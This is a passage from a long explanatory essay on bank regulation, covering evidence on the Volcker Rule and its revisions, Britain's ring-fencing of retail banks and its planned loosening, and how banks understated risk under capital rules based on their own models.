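Other new regulations took effect in the same years, so a simple before-and-after comparison could include their effects as well as the Volcker Rule's. But the agencies phased in the rule's requirement that banks send supervisors detailed figures on their trading risks. Banks with at least $50 billion of trading assets and liabilities had to start reporting in June 2014, those with $25 billion to $50 billion in April 2016, and those with $10 billion to $25 billion in December 2016. Falato and colleagues compared the banks that had started reporting with those that had not. Reporting accounted for between half and two thirds of the fall in exposure to share prices. Banks exempt from reporting showed no fall around June 2014.

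That is probably the most useful result for anyone designing a ban. The prohibition covered all these banks from April 2014, but much of the change came only when a bank had to show its figures to a supervisor. Most of the absolute AI bans that Schwab and colleagues counted don't specify any way to detect a breach.

The rule did less to reduce other risks. Banks' exposure to credit risk did not change, and it was concentrated in large banks and in those that had failed one of the Fed's stress tests. Exposure to the dollar increased when banks began reporting. Currency trading is outside the ban, so banks seem to have shifted some of their risk-taking there, although the increase was much smaller than the exposure to shares that had disappeared. Total trading revenue hardly fell, which suggests that banks replaced at least some of the lost profits with fees and other income from customers.

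The study's main weakness is its short "before" period, the 15 months from January 2013 to March 2014. The banks had known for more than two years that the ban was coming, and several had already announced that they were closing their proprietary trading desks, so the estimate leaves out whatever they had cut by then. Share prices were also rising fast, so the estimate may depend on an unusual period.

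Keppo and Korte, two economists who summarised their research for VoxEU in 2014, reached a less favourable conclusion. Using ten years of quarterly data on all American bank holding companies, they compared those with large trading books, which they assumed the rule would affect most, with the rest. After the Act passed, the companies with large trading books reduced those books by more, relative to total assets. But their overall risk, measured partly by distance from default, fell no more than at the other companies, and if anything fell less.

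Their explanation is that a bank has a level of risk it wants to run, and the ban did not change that level. Trading books also contain hedges, which gain when the bank's ordinary lending does badly. A bank that gives up some trading risk can hedge its lending less and keep the same overall risk. The data give this some support. At the most affected companies, trading returns and banking returns became more closely correlated after the Act, which is what would happen if the banks were hedging less in their trading books.

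The two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because they cover different years. Keppo and Korte treated everything after July 2010 as the period after the change, and they were writing a year before the deadline for full compliance. Much of that period comes before Falato and colleagues' data begin. Banks may have closed their openly proprietary desks soon after the Act, kept similar exposures elsewhere in the trading book, and given those up when supervisors began collecting figures. The effect of the reporting requirement fits this explanation, though neither study tests it directly.

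The studies also measured different things. Falato and colleagues measured how the trading book responded to share prices, while Keppo and Korte measured the risk of the whole company. A bank that stops betting on shares can make riskier loans instead, so its overall risk need not fall. Falato and colleagues report that two standard measures of a bank's vulnerability in a market-wide crisis also fell, which is evidence against a complete offset. But banks were building up capital at the time, which would also have improved those measures. There is good evidence that the rule removed most of one risk in the trading book, but much weaker evidence that it made banks safer overall.

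Bui and Putnins found that the rule made banks more alike. Traders who bet for the bank may bet differently at different banks, while serving customers is much the same everywhere. Banks that are alike are more likely to lose money at the same time, so a rule that makes each bank a little safer can still do less for the system as a whole. The banks that entered investment banking before 1999 had a similar problem.

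Falato and colleagues also estimate that the ban improved financial stability as much as raising capital requirements by 2 percent of market risk-weighted assets, which are trading positions weighted by how risky they are. By this rough comparison, Congress could have achieved the same benefit by letting the trading continue and requiring banks to hold more capital. The capital would also have protected banks against other trading losses, and supervisors would not have needed to judge why a bank made a trade. However, they would have needed to measure the risk of each position correctly, and the crisis had just shown that such measurements could be badly wrong.

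### Whether bonds became harder to sell

The most common objection to the rule is that it makes bonds harder to sell, particularly in a panic. Many corporate bonds trade rarely, so a seller in a hurry needs a dealer who will buy now and look for another buyer later. In the meantime the dealer bears the risk that the price will fall, and expects to earn something for it. The economist Darrell Duffie argued in 2012, while the agencies were still writing the rule, that it would make banks less able to buy and hold bonds in this way. A bank that wants to avoid trouble with supervisors will hold fewer bonds and turn away large or awkward sales, and investors will get worse prices.

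The test of expected demand could make this worse when a bond's issuer is in trouble. In the example, the bank could justify holding $30 million of the manufacturer's bonds because customers were buying $10 million a week. If the manufacturer gets into difficulty and purchases drop to $2 million a week, three weeks of sales would justify only $6 million. The bank then has the least room to buy when the pension fund is desperate to sell. Supervisors can allow for the state of the market, but a cautious bank may not want to rely on that.

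Bao, O'Hara and Zhou (2018) studied such moments, when a company's bonds lose their investment-grade rating and many holders want to sell at once. They found that each trade in these bonds moved the price further after the rule than before. Dealers not covered by the rule took over some of the business, but not enough to make up for the banks' pullback. Another study cited by Falato and colleagues, by Allahrakha and colleagues, found that investors were also paying more to trade corporate bonds.

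The usual reply is that something else was responsible. Anderson and Stulz pointed out that the same dealers were adjusting to Basel III, the international capital rules agreed after the crisis, which made it more expensive to hold bonds. But Bao and colleagues found that dealers under the Volcker Rule pulled back even when the new capital rules did not constrain them much. Other researchers who looked at the market more broadly found mixed effects or none. These findings are compatible if the rule does little harm on an ordinary day and some harm in a bad week. A supporter could add that sellers had been getting good prices partly at the taxpayer's risk, since the buyers were insured banks. That is a reason to accept the harm, but the evidence from downgraded bonds still suggests that the rule did some.

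### The revisions of 2019 and 2020

Banks also complained about the cost of proving that their trades were legal. In May 2018 Congress eased the rule, mostly for small banks and those with little trading. Larger changes were unlikely to pass a divided Congress, and Fortune (2018) described regulators as crucial to President Trump's efforts to loosen restrictions on the biggest banks. On 30 May the Fed proposed an overhaul that would sort banks by whether their trading was significant, moderate or limited (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed Proposes Overhaul of Volcker Rule to Tailor Compliance Burdens*, 2018). The FDIC and the Comptroller approved the final version on 20 August 2019 (Debevoise, *Revisions to the Regulations Implementing the Volcker Rule*, 2019), and the other agencies followed.

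GlobalCapital's *Volcker rule undergoes slimming regime* reports that the top tier now starts at $20 billion of trading assets. Only banks above that threshold need the full compliance programme or have to report their trading figures. The reporting threshold had been $10 billion.

The agencies also shifted the burden of proof. Under the 2013 rules, they presumed that a position was proprietary if the bank held it for less than 60 days, unless the bank could show otherwise. In 2019 they replaced this with a presumption that positions held for 60 days or more fall outside the ban. The new presumption applies to banks that still use the test of short-term purpose. Banks with larger trading books now take their definition of a trading position from the capital rules instead. Supervisors also presume that a market-making desk is complying if it sets limits to match expected customer demand and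 keeps to them.

The list of exclusions also grew to cover trades that a bank makes by mistake, some matched pairs of swaps that it arranges for customers, and hedges of its rights to collect mortgage payments. None of these is an obvious way to gamble with deposits, and excluding them probably saved everyone some work.

The change in reporting is harder to judge. The six largest banks hold more than three quarters of the sector's trading assets, so supervisors still receive figures on most of the trading. But much of the original rule's effect seems to have come from reporting, and some of the banks that began reporting in December 2016 no longer have to. Falato and colleagues' data end in June 2017, so their favourable results apply to the stricter version of the rule.

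The Volcker Rule eroded differently from Glass-Steagall, under which the Fed raised a percentage limit until large mergers became practical. The agencies could not alter the Volcker Rule's test of expected demand because it was in the statute, and the test was still in the U.S. Code in May 2026. But they could change the definition of a trading position, the burden of proof and the number of banks under close watch.

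In 2020 the agencies eased the other half of the ban, which limits the funds in which banks may invest. They exempted qualifying venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies. But national banks must also obey older laws on what they may own, which the OCC enforces. The OCC's *Investments*, a bulletin issued in November 2021, reminded banks that these laws prohibited most equity investments in venture capital funds, whether or not the Volcker Rule allowed them. The consultancy FedFin's *Venture-Capital Investment Restriction* interpreted the bulletin as undoing part of the 2020 change for the banks that the OCC supervises.

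According to Newsroom America's *OCC Confirms National Banks May Make Non-Controlling Venture Capital Fund Investments* (2026), on 2 December 2026 the OCC withdrew the 2021 bulletin and published Interpretive Letter 1199, which explains when a national bank may buy a stake in a venture capital fund. The bank must not control the fund, and the fund may do only what a bank is allowed to do. The investment must also be "convenient and useful" to the bank's business, so a passive stake held only for its return does not qualify. A bank could probably justify investing in a fund that backs payment software it hopes to use, but would struggle to justify investing in one that backs drug companies.

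The letter does not change the Volcker Rule, so a bank still has to check that the rule permits the fund. Since 2020 that check has been easy to pass for a fund that meets the definition of venture capital. National banks can therefore invest in young companies more freely than they could a month earlier, but a trader who buys the manufacturer's bonds because the price looks likely to rise is still breaking the law.

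## The British ring-fence around retail banking

In response to the financial crisis, Britain separated retail from investment banking but still lets one group own both. The group must run them as separate companies, and the retail bank, which the law calls a ring-fenced body, must be able to carry on if the rest of the group fails.

The proposal came from the Independent Commission on Banking, which the government set up in June 2010 under the economist John Vickers. The Commission considered and rejected a complete split, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's summary, *The Independent Commission on Banking Final Report* (2011). It wanted to protect the accounts and overdrafts that households and small firms depend on, and to enable the authorities to deal with a failing bank without taxpayers' money. It also expected banks to take fewer risks if they could not count on a government rescue.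 Parliament passed the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act in December 2013, and the banks had until 1 January 2019 to comply.

### What goes inside

The Act originally applied to groups with more than £25 billion of core deposits, mostly the savings of individuals and small businesses. Building societies, which their members own, are exempt. The Act also required an independent review once the system was running, which Keith Skeoch chaired. The Ring-fencing and Proprietary Trading Independent Review's *Final Report* (2022), usually known as the Skeoch Review, describes how the rules divided a bank's business.

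| Where it may sit | Activities |
|---|---|
| Only in the ring-fenced bank | Deposits and overdrafts for individuals and small businesses |
| In either company | Mortgages, lending to companies, trade finance, deposits from large companies, very simple derivatives for business customers |
| Only outside | Trading securities and commodities on the bank's own account, most lending to other financial institutions, operations outside the European Economic Area |

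Banks had a lot of choice over the activities in the middle row. Barclays and HSBC kept their ring-fenced banks fairly small, while Lloyds and NatWest put most of their business inside. The rules are stricter about links between the ring-fenced bank and the rest of its group. The ring-fenced bank must meet capital and liquidity requirements on its own, have independent governance, and deal with its sister companies as it would with unrelated firms. Otherwise a group could lend its customers' deposits to its own investment bank.

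Vickers has called the American arrangements that remained after 1999 "a light form of ring-fencing". The British version is stricter because it restricts lending to financial institutions and opening branches abroad, both of which American deposit-taking banks may do. It is also easier to check than the Volcker Rule, because supervisors mostly need to know which company made a trade rather than why.

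### The power to split a bank

A group that owns both companies has a permanent reason to test the barrier, because deposits are a cheap way to pay for investment banking. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of MPs and peers, expected banks to test it. Its chairman, Andrew Tyrie, said history showed that they would unless they had a reason not to, according to The Global Treasurer's *UK Banking Review Calls for Reforms to be Tougher* (2012). The committee wanted to "electrify" the fence by letting the authorities break up a bank that tried to get round it, or even break up the whole sector. It told Parliament that the fence would be much more likely to fail eventually without these powers.

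The Act lets the regulator require an individual banking group to split. Under *Part 9B Ring-fencing* of the main financial services statute, the regulator must give written reasons, send the Treasury a copy, and allow at least 14 days for objections. Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Bill Debate* (2013) records the government's explanation of the later steps to MPs. The group gets at least a year to put things right. If the regulator still wants a split, it issues a warning notice, and the group then has five years to complete the separation. The Treasury must approve the split.

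A bank could therefore keep its investment arm for more than six years after the first notice, though the eventual punishment is expensive. The government meant it to deter banks that "game" the fence as well as those that break the rules, so it covers some of the avoidance that Kane thought officials could rarely punish.

The Skeoch Review found no evidence that any bank was undermining the fence or "tunnelling under" it. It is hard to tell whether the reserve power was the reason, because the system had been running for only about three years, the regulator was watching closely, and banks had little need to look for loopholes while they had plenty of cheap money.

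### Safer retail banks, at a price

The panel concluded that retail banking had become safer since the crisis and that the fence had contributed. Much of the improvement came from international rules that applied to all large banks, whose main capital ratio was more than three times its 2007 level. The fence added a distinct company that supervisors could examine without first separating it from a trading business. It did little for banks that were already simple.

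The ring-fence was also less useful in a bank failure than the Commission had hoped. Under the original plan, the authorities could save the retail bank and let the rest go into insolvency. But companies outside the fence also provide services the economy depends on, such as corporate banking and lending between financial institutions. The Bank of England told the panel that putting such a company into insolvency would not be a credible option.

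The panel gave more credit to Britain's resolution regime, the powers that let the Bank of England take charge of a failing bank. Its main tool is the "bail-in", which makes shareholders and lenders absorb the losses and rebuild the bank's capital. The regime covers the whole banking group, including the parts outside the ring-fence.

Banks reported spending about £2.9 billion to set up the ring-fence and £1.5 billion a year to run it. The setup cost was near the top of the Treasury's forecast range, and the annual cost was below the bottom of its range. The ring-fence also made the ring-fenced banks less diversified, because so much of their lending went into British mortgages.

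The rigid rules hurt customers. The ban on dealing with "relevant financial institutions" was aimed at firms that could spread trouble through the financial system, but the definition also caught high-street mortgage brokers and financial advisers. One small firm told the panel that it had been left without even a basic savings account. Banks also stopped offering some permitted services because they feared breaching the rules and wanted to save on compliance. A medium-sized business could need products that the ring-fenced bank could not sell, yet be too small to interest the investment bank.

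Germany has a softer rule. A German bank has to move certain risky trading out of its deposit-taking company only if its trading assets pass a threshold, such as €100 billion. The panel found that no bank has ever had to do this, because all of them stayed below the thresholds or stopped the trading. The rule may still have succeeded if its aim was to keep deposit-takers' trading small.

### Where the lending went

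*Separating Retail and Investment Banking* (Chavaz and Elliott, 2021) shows how the ring-fence affected ordinary lending. It starts with a hypothetical bank that has £80 of mortgages and £20 of investment banking assets, funded by £60 of deposits and £40 borrowed in the financial markets. Before the ring-fence, deposits funded 60 percent of all the bank's assets. Afterwards, all £60 of deposits had to stay with the mortgages, so deposits funded 75 percent of the mortgages and none of the investment banking.

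At the five groups that had to restructure, the deposit share rose by 18 percentage points on average inside the fence and fell by 45 points outside it. The size of the change varied a lot, since a bank with a big trading business had more to move out. The economists used this variation, and also the fact that banks knew from 2013 what would happen in 2019. A one-year mortgage issued in January 2017 would be gone before the fence took effect. A five-year mortgage issued on the same day would spend 60 percent of its life behind the fence. For mortgages, the equation is roughly

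interest rate = β × F × P + everything else.

F is the rise in the bank's deposit share, and P is the fraction of the mortgage's fixed-rate period that falls after January 2019. The method compares different loans from the same bank in the same month, so a shock to the whole bank, such as the Brexit referendum, should not distort the result.

The data covered more than four million mortgages issued from 2010 to mid-2019. The estimate of β was about −0.9, so a 22-point rise in the deposit share lowered the interest rate by about 0.2 percentage points, or £280 a year on the average loan of £140,000. The same rise increased a bank's share of the market for a given type of mortgage by 3.3 points.

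Lending outside the fence shrank. The economists looked at syndicated loans, which several banks make together to a large company. When a bank's deposit share fell by 11 percentage points, its contributions to these loans were 6 percent smaller and it took part in 15 percent fewer of them. Lending to foreign borrowers fell more than lending to British ones.

The ring-fenced banks did not seek out riskier borrowers, but competition from their cheaper mortgages led smaller banks to lend more to people borrowing over 90 percent of a home's value. *Separating deposit-taking from investment banking* (Chavaz and Elliott, 2020), a summary for the Bank's staff blog, attributes to the ring-fence about 30 percent of the rise in such lending at small banks between 2013 and 2019, but only about 10 percent of the overall fall in mortgage rates relative to market rates. This is a form of Goodhart's boundary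 problem in which risk moved to banks outside the rule through ordinary competition rather than evasion.

The Skeoch panel was more doubtful about the effect on mortgages. HSBC told the panel that its push into mortgages had nothing to do with ring-fencing, and the panel concluded that ring-fencing had "at most, a minor impact". A bank's account of its own motives is weaker evidence than the study's data on four million loans, though the two are compatible if the fence lowered the cost of a strategy that HSBC already favoured. The study does not address whether the fence would help in a crisis. *Side effects of separating retail and investment banking* (Chavaz and Elliott, 2026), the version published in the Review of Finance in May 2026, makes the same point and argues that governments have to weigh these everyday effects against the protection the fence offers.

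### The loosening of 2025 and 2026

The first changes took effect on 4 February 2025. The government raised the ring-fencing threshold from £25 billion to £35 billion of core deposits and exempted most retail-focused banks whose trading assets were below 10 percent of their core capital. It also let ring-fenced banks sell a few more derivatives and buy small stakes in small companies. The higher threshold by itself looks more like an update to the rule than a weakening of it, since the old one dated from 2013 and deposits had grown.

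Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, ordered a broader review in July 2025. The resulting report, HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026), was published in May 2026 and goes much further. Its main proposal is a "New Growth Allowance" that would let a ring-fenced bank do otherwise forbidden business worth up to 10 percent of its credit risk-weighted assets (its loans and similar exposures, counted at more or less than face value depending on how risky they are). The Treasury thinks the allowance could make up to £80 billion of financing available for businesses and infrastructure.

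The Treasury, using research by Chavaz and Elliott, says that deposits cost ring-fenced banks about 0.7 percentage points less than market borrowing between 2010 and 2019. So a growing company may pay more for its loans if it needs a product that ring-fenced banks are forbidden to offer and has to move to the investment bank or another lender. On a £10 million loan, the difference could be £70,000 a year. But one purpose of the fence was to stop banks from using cheap, government-insured deposits to fund riskier business.

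In the consultation that followed in July 2026, under the same title, HM Treasury proposes to count the new business in the total from which it calculates the 10 percent, as the Fed did in its old revenue test. A bank with £90 billion of other credit risk-weighted assets could therefore add £10 billion if the new business carried only credit risk. That might be £10 billion of loans counted at full value, or £20 billion of safer loans counted at half.

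The Treasury would average the figures over 36 months to smooth out sudden changes, so a bank of constant size that used 5 percent for two years could use 20 percent in the third and still average 10 percent. Separate caps on market risk would limit how much of that 20 percent could be trading, and the Treasury asked whether those caps should change too.

The July proposals would also let ring-fenced banks sell more kinds of derivatives and lend to more kinds of funds. At the same time, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, proposed deleting its rules against sharing operational services, such as computer systems, across the ring-fence.

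The consultation closed on 8 September. The Treasury plans to publish a draft order and to put the final version before Parliament in 2027, once a new Financial Services and Markets Bill has passed. Law360's *UK Gov't To Temporarily Raise Bank Surcharge To 6%* reports that John Healey, who had succeeded Reeves as chancellor, raised a tax on banks in the autumn Budget.

### Whether other safeguards can do the job

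The government argues that the fence dates from a time when Britain had few other defences. Banks now hold much more capital, and the Bank of England can bail in a failing group. The consultancy PwC reports that the PRA thinks its rules on shared services largely duplicate newer rules that require banks to keep critical services running while the authorities deal with a failure. The Treasury wants to go further and remove the PRA's duty to make ring-fencing rules where other rules already serve the purpose.

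The Skeoch panel supplied much of this argument, but in 2022 it thought the fence worth keeping "at present", partly because the authorities could not yet be sure of resolving a large bank. A year later Credit Suisse collapsed. The Swiss authorities had required it to put its domestic business in a separate company that could survive the failure of the rest, and they also had a resolution plan. They used neither and instead arranged a takeover by UBS with public guarantees. Their decision is a reason to be wary of giving up one safeguard because another exists on paper.

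The other safeguards are also changing. In July 2026 the Bank of England planned to loosen capital rules while warning of growing economic risks (Norman, 2026, *Bank of England to relax capital rules despite risks warning*). It has also promised to review how the output floor, which limits how far banks' own risk models can reduce their capital requirements, applies to ring-fenced banks. If ministers relax the fence because capital is high, and the Bank then relaxes capital requirements, nobody may be assessing the combined effect.

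Opponents of loosening the ring-fence worry about a slow return to pre-2008 banking. When Reeves announced her review, the Guardian columnist Pratley (2025) warned in *Tread carefully with reform of bank ringfencing, chancellor* that scrapping the fence entirely would risk another crisis, though nobody in government has proposed that. The closer parallel is Glass-Steagall, whose limit on otherwise forbidden business rose from 5 to 10 to 25 percent without any change in the law. The British allowance would start at 10 percent, and banks could then ask for a higher limit.

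The Treasury would set the number by order, so the PRA could not raise it alone as the Fed did. But the Treasury also wants to move much of the detail on forbidden activities out of legislation and into PRA rules, which the PRA can waive or modify for individual banks. Parliament would have to approve the transfer, and the purpose of the fence would stay in the Act. After that, much would depend on the PRA, which also has a secondary duty to promote growth and competitiveness. Banks would have to publish how they use the allowance, but the planned disclosures cover which sectors and British customers benefit and would include little about risk.

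The government did refuse the change that would have mattered most, which was to let banks lend deposits to their own investment banks without holding capital against the loans. Some banks had asked for this, but other ring-fenced banks objected that it could damage depositors' confidence in the system. The Treasury agreed, saying it would make the retail and investment banks too dependent on each other. The Treasury will review the £35 billion threshold in 2028 with a view to raising it, and the PRA will review its own ring-fencing rules that year.

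## Bank capital rules that rely on the banks' own risk models

The British government's case for relaxing the ring-fence depends largely on capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or taxpayers lose anything. Capital rules are also the main way that finance manages risky activities instead of prohibiting them. A bank may lend to almost anyone if it has enough capital for the risk, so somebody has to measure the risk. Since 2007, international rules have let large banks measure much of it themselves, using models their supervisors approve.

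### How a risk weight sets capital

Regulators multiply each loan by a risk weight, a percentage meant to reflect how risky the loan is. The bank must then hold capital equal to a fixed share of the result. With the basic share of 8 percent,

capital = loan × risk weight × 8%.

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main economies, agreed on the first international weights in 1988. There were only five, from 0 to 100 percent, and ordinary company loans got 100 percent. A €10 million loan needed €800,000 of capital whether the borrower was a solid utility or a struggling airline. The airline paid more interest, so a bank that wanted the best return on its capital had a reason to lend to the airline. The best argument for using models is still that flat weights pushed banks towards the risks the rules were supposed to restrain.

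The Committee's second agreement, Basel II, was meant to solve the problem. A bank could keep using standard weights or ask its supervisor for permission to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. Under the advanced version, the bank also estimated how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. The Committee's formula, which the bank could not change, then turned these estimates into a risk weight based on the losses to expect in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse.

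The conditions for this permission were demanding, at least on paper. In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years before the model could set its capital. It had to check the model against actual defaults every year. It had to move whole portfolios to the new system on an agreed timetable, so it could not move only the loans that would benefit most.

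### What a low estimate saves

Suppose a bank lends €10 million to a company, without collateral, and estimates the company's probability of default at 0.38 percent, the median estimate in the German data discussed below. The formula gives a risk weight of 65 percent, so the bank needs about €520,000 of capital. If the true probability is 0.49 percent, the weight should be 73 percent and the capital €585,000. If it is 0.54 percent, the weight should be 76 percent and the capital about €610,000.

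Moving its estimate by about a tenth or a sixth of a percentage point has saved the bank between €65,000 and €90,000 in capital, which can support another €1.2 million to €1.7 million of similar loans. Nobody can check the estimate against this one borrower, who will either default or not. A supervisor needs several years of data on hundreds or thousands of loans to tell whether the model was optimistic or the bank was unlucky.

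The formula's risk weights rise steeply when the probability of default is close to zero and more slowly after that, so a bank saves the most capital by rating fairly safe borrowers as extremely safe.

### What German banks reported

The best evidence on how banks used this freedom comes from Germany. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used the central bank's register of large loans to compare banks' estimates with what happened to the borrowers. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the data applied to use their own models, but they made about half of the loans.

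Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, which took years. In the meantime, a bank's own estimates determined the capital required for some of its loans, while others were still under standard risk weights. The bank had to report default estimates for both, so the economists could compare the two groups of loans within the same bank.

Their 2021 working paper, an earlier version of the article, covers 2008 to 2012. For loans where the banks' estimates determined capital requirements, the banks predicted on average that 1.76 percent would default within a year, and 2.59 percent did. For loans where the estimates had no effect on capital, the same banks predicted 2.62 percent, and 2.17 percent defaulted. The banks therefore underestimated defaults only where lower estimates reduced their capital requirements. In a 2016 version, published by the European Central Bank, the predictions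 for model-based loans were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low.

The working paper sorts the model-based loans into four equal groups by estimated probability of default. The loans that looked safest had the largest errors relative to their estimates, as one would expect from the shape of the formula.

| Estimated probability of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured loans, using estimates | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
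|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| About 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| About 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76 percent more than the rules required. The safest-looking group accounts for €24.4 billion of that. This rough figure probably overstates the shortfall from what regulators intended, since the period includes a severe recession and the formula is meant to use average default rates over many years. But the recession also hit the banks' other loans, for which their default estimates were slightly too high, and the gap persisted through the recovery.

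Because the safest-looking borrowers might have differed from the rest, Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two banks at once, where only one of the banks used its estimate to set capital. Both banks estimated the chance that the same company would default within a year, and the bank whose capital depended on its estimate gave a figure 22 to 29 percent lower. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same company than better-capitalised banks did.

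### Whether the banks knew

These results could also arise without any bank trying to understate its risks. If several banks compete for a customer, the one whose model gives the lowest estimate of that customer's risk can offer the best terms and will often win the business. Each bank then ends up with borrowers whose risk its model underestimates.

Interest rates suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Banks charged an average of 8.8 percent on model-based loans and 7.9 percent on the others, and the gap remained when the economists compared loans to the same company in the same year. The banks seem to have known that the model-based loans were riskier than they reported. However, the economists had to infer the rates from company accounts and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

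It also seems unlikely that the errors arose because banks moved their most flattering portfolios to the new system first. Banks' estimates for existing loans did not fall when a portfolio moved, and the larger errors came with new lending. Among model-based loans, the shortfall in 2009 was 0.8 percentage points larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before it. Loans under standard weights showed no such difference.

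This suggests that the banks changed the inputs to the approved models and left the models alone. A loan officer who hears that a customer is about to lose a big contract has less reason to record it if doing so will raise the bank's capital requirement. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for its value. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, who also described the boundary problem. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they doubt that models written by the supervisors would have avoided the problem.

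Supervisors could not easily notice, because they examined hundreds of models one at a time, each with few defaults to learn from, and did not see the interest rates. Reporting helped under the Volcker Rule, where supervisors could compare a bank's trading profits with its account of its own trades. In the German case, however, the reported number itself set the bank's capital.

The approved models did rank borrowers by risk better than those still waiting for approval. Banks that used them increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to other banks, mostly to companies with low estimated risk, as the reform intended. But banks also understated these companies' risk the most. The cost of the system kept smaller banks out, so the largest banks, whose failure would do the most damage, gained market share.

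### Trading books

Banks had been using their own models for trading risk since the late 1990s. The rules set capital by multiplying the bank's value at risk by at least three. Supervisors then count how many times in the past year of about 250 trading days the bank lost more than its model predicted. A good model should produce one of these "exceptions" about every hundred days, or two or three a year. Up to four exceptions carry no penalty, and beyond that the multiplier rises in steps to a maximum of four.

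Suppose a bank's true value at risk is $100 million. If the bank reports that figure, it needs about $300 million of capital. If it reports $80 million instead, and its daily results follow a bell curve, it should have about eight exceptions a year. Eight exceptions raise the multiplier from 3 to 3.75, which brings the requirement back to $300 million. But this penalty applies only after the exceptions have happened. Until then the bank needs just $240 million, and a bank short of capital may care much more about this quarter than about next year.

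*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that banks behaved as this reasoning would suggest. When a bank's equity capital fell, it had substantially more exceptions in the following quarter, which means that its reported risk had become too low. The effect was strongest among banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress, so the reports were least informative when supervisors most needed them. The penalty rises in steps, which gives some banks more to gain from underreporting than others, and the paper found more underreporting where the gain was larger.

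### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on supposed hedges made with credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, made the trades. Other traders called Bruno Iksil, who worked there, the "London Whale" because his trades were so large.

Capital rules played a part from the start. According to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by a US Senate subcommittee, the bank told the office in late 2011 to reduce its risk-weighted assets. Selling the positions would have been expensive, so the traders added new ones meant to offset them. The portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

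In January the office's value at risk went over its limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit. At the end of the month the bank switched to a new model that the office had developed, and the measured risk fell by about half. That put the traders back within their limit, so they could keep buying. JPMorgan told investors in April that the office's average value at risk for the quarter had been $67 million. In May it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million.

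JPMorgan's task force reported in 2013 that the new model ran on spreadsheets and that staff copied data between them by hand. One formula divided a change in rates by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which halved the result and made the market look less volatile than it was. The task force also found some evidence that the bank's model reviewers had hurried because the office was over its limit.

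The spreadsheet error seems to have been an accident. But the office had wanted a model that showed less risk, and people are less likely to look for mistakes in a result they hoped for. Early in the year, another of the bank's models, used for capital purposes, had estimated that the portfolio could lose about $6.3 billion over twelve months. A risk manager wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage", and the bank's staff chose to trust the more convenient model.

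### Haldane's case for simple rules

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, made the best-known argument against this approach in an August 2012 speech, *The dog and the frisbee*, written with his colleague Vasileios Madouros. The speech starts with the fact that dogs are good at catching frisbees, even though it is a hard problem in physics. A dog runs so that its angle of view to the frisbee stays about the same. Haldane thought that regulators facing an uncertain world should also look for simple rules that work well enough.

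Haldane's argument is partly statistical. A large bank may have more than a hundred models with thousands of parameters, but only a few decades of data, with few crises, to estimate them from. A complicated model fitted to so little data will partly describe chance events. The Basel agreements also grew from 30 pages in the first to 616 in the third, and Haldane thought that complexity helps banks more than supervisors, because every extra category gives a bank another opportunity to reduce its capital.

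He tested the idea on about 100 large banks as they stood at the end of 2006. The leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets without any risk weights, distinguished the banks that later failed from the survivors better than the risk-weighted ratio did. He wanted regulators to put the leverage ratio on an equal footing with risk-weighted capital and to rely less on internal models.

This evidence has two weaknesses. A leverage ratio treats a government bond like a loan to a struggling airline, so a bank constrained only by that ratio would again have an incentive to take more risk. And in 2006 many of the large banks outside the United States did not have to meet a leverage ratio, so they had little reason to manipulate it. Goodhart's law applies to simple measures as well, which is a good argument for using both kinds of measure, as Haldane's proposal did, since a bank that games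 one may still be constrained by the other.

The German results support his doubts about models more directly than his own test does. But they don't show that simple weights would have been better overall, because none of these studies weighed the missing capital against the benefits of the extra lending.

### The retreat from models

The output floor, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, requires a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. Suppose the standard weights give €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion. The bank must then use €72.5 billion, and its capital requirement, at 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion.

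Once a bank has reached the floor, lowering its estimates further saves no capital. But if the standard weights give €100 billion and a bank's models give €80 billion, the bank can still lower its total by €7.5 billion before it reaches the floor. For a bank at the floor, an additional loan requires 72.5 percent of the capital it would need under the standard weights, so part of the old preference for risky borrowers returns. The Committee also set minimum default estimates and limited which assets banks may model. Governments have been introducing these changes slowly, against opposition from the banks.

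American regulators have proposed going further. The largest American banks already calculate their capital with both standard weights and their own models, and must satisfy both requirements, so the models can raise their requirements but not lower them below the standard level. *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026), a March 2026 memo to the Fed's Board, recommended ending the model-based calculation for credit risk and for operational risk, which covers losses from things like fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. The new charge for operational risk would depend on a bank's income and expenses, which are much harder to skew than an estimate of default risk.

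The memo cites complexity, burden and inconsistency between banks as reasons for the change, and says the replacement would be more robust. The proposal would still let banks use internal models for trading risk where the data and models are good enough, because models can account for positions that offset each other. Trading risk is where Begley and colleagues found that banks understated their risk, although the proposal would also change how banks measure losses in stressed markets.

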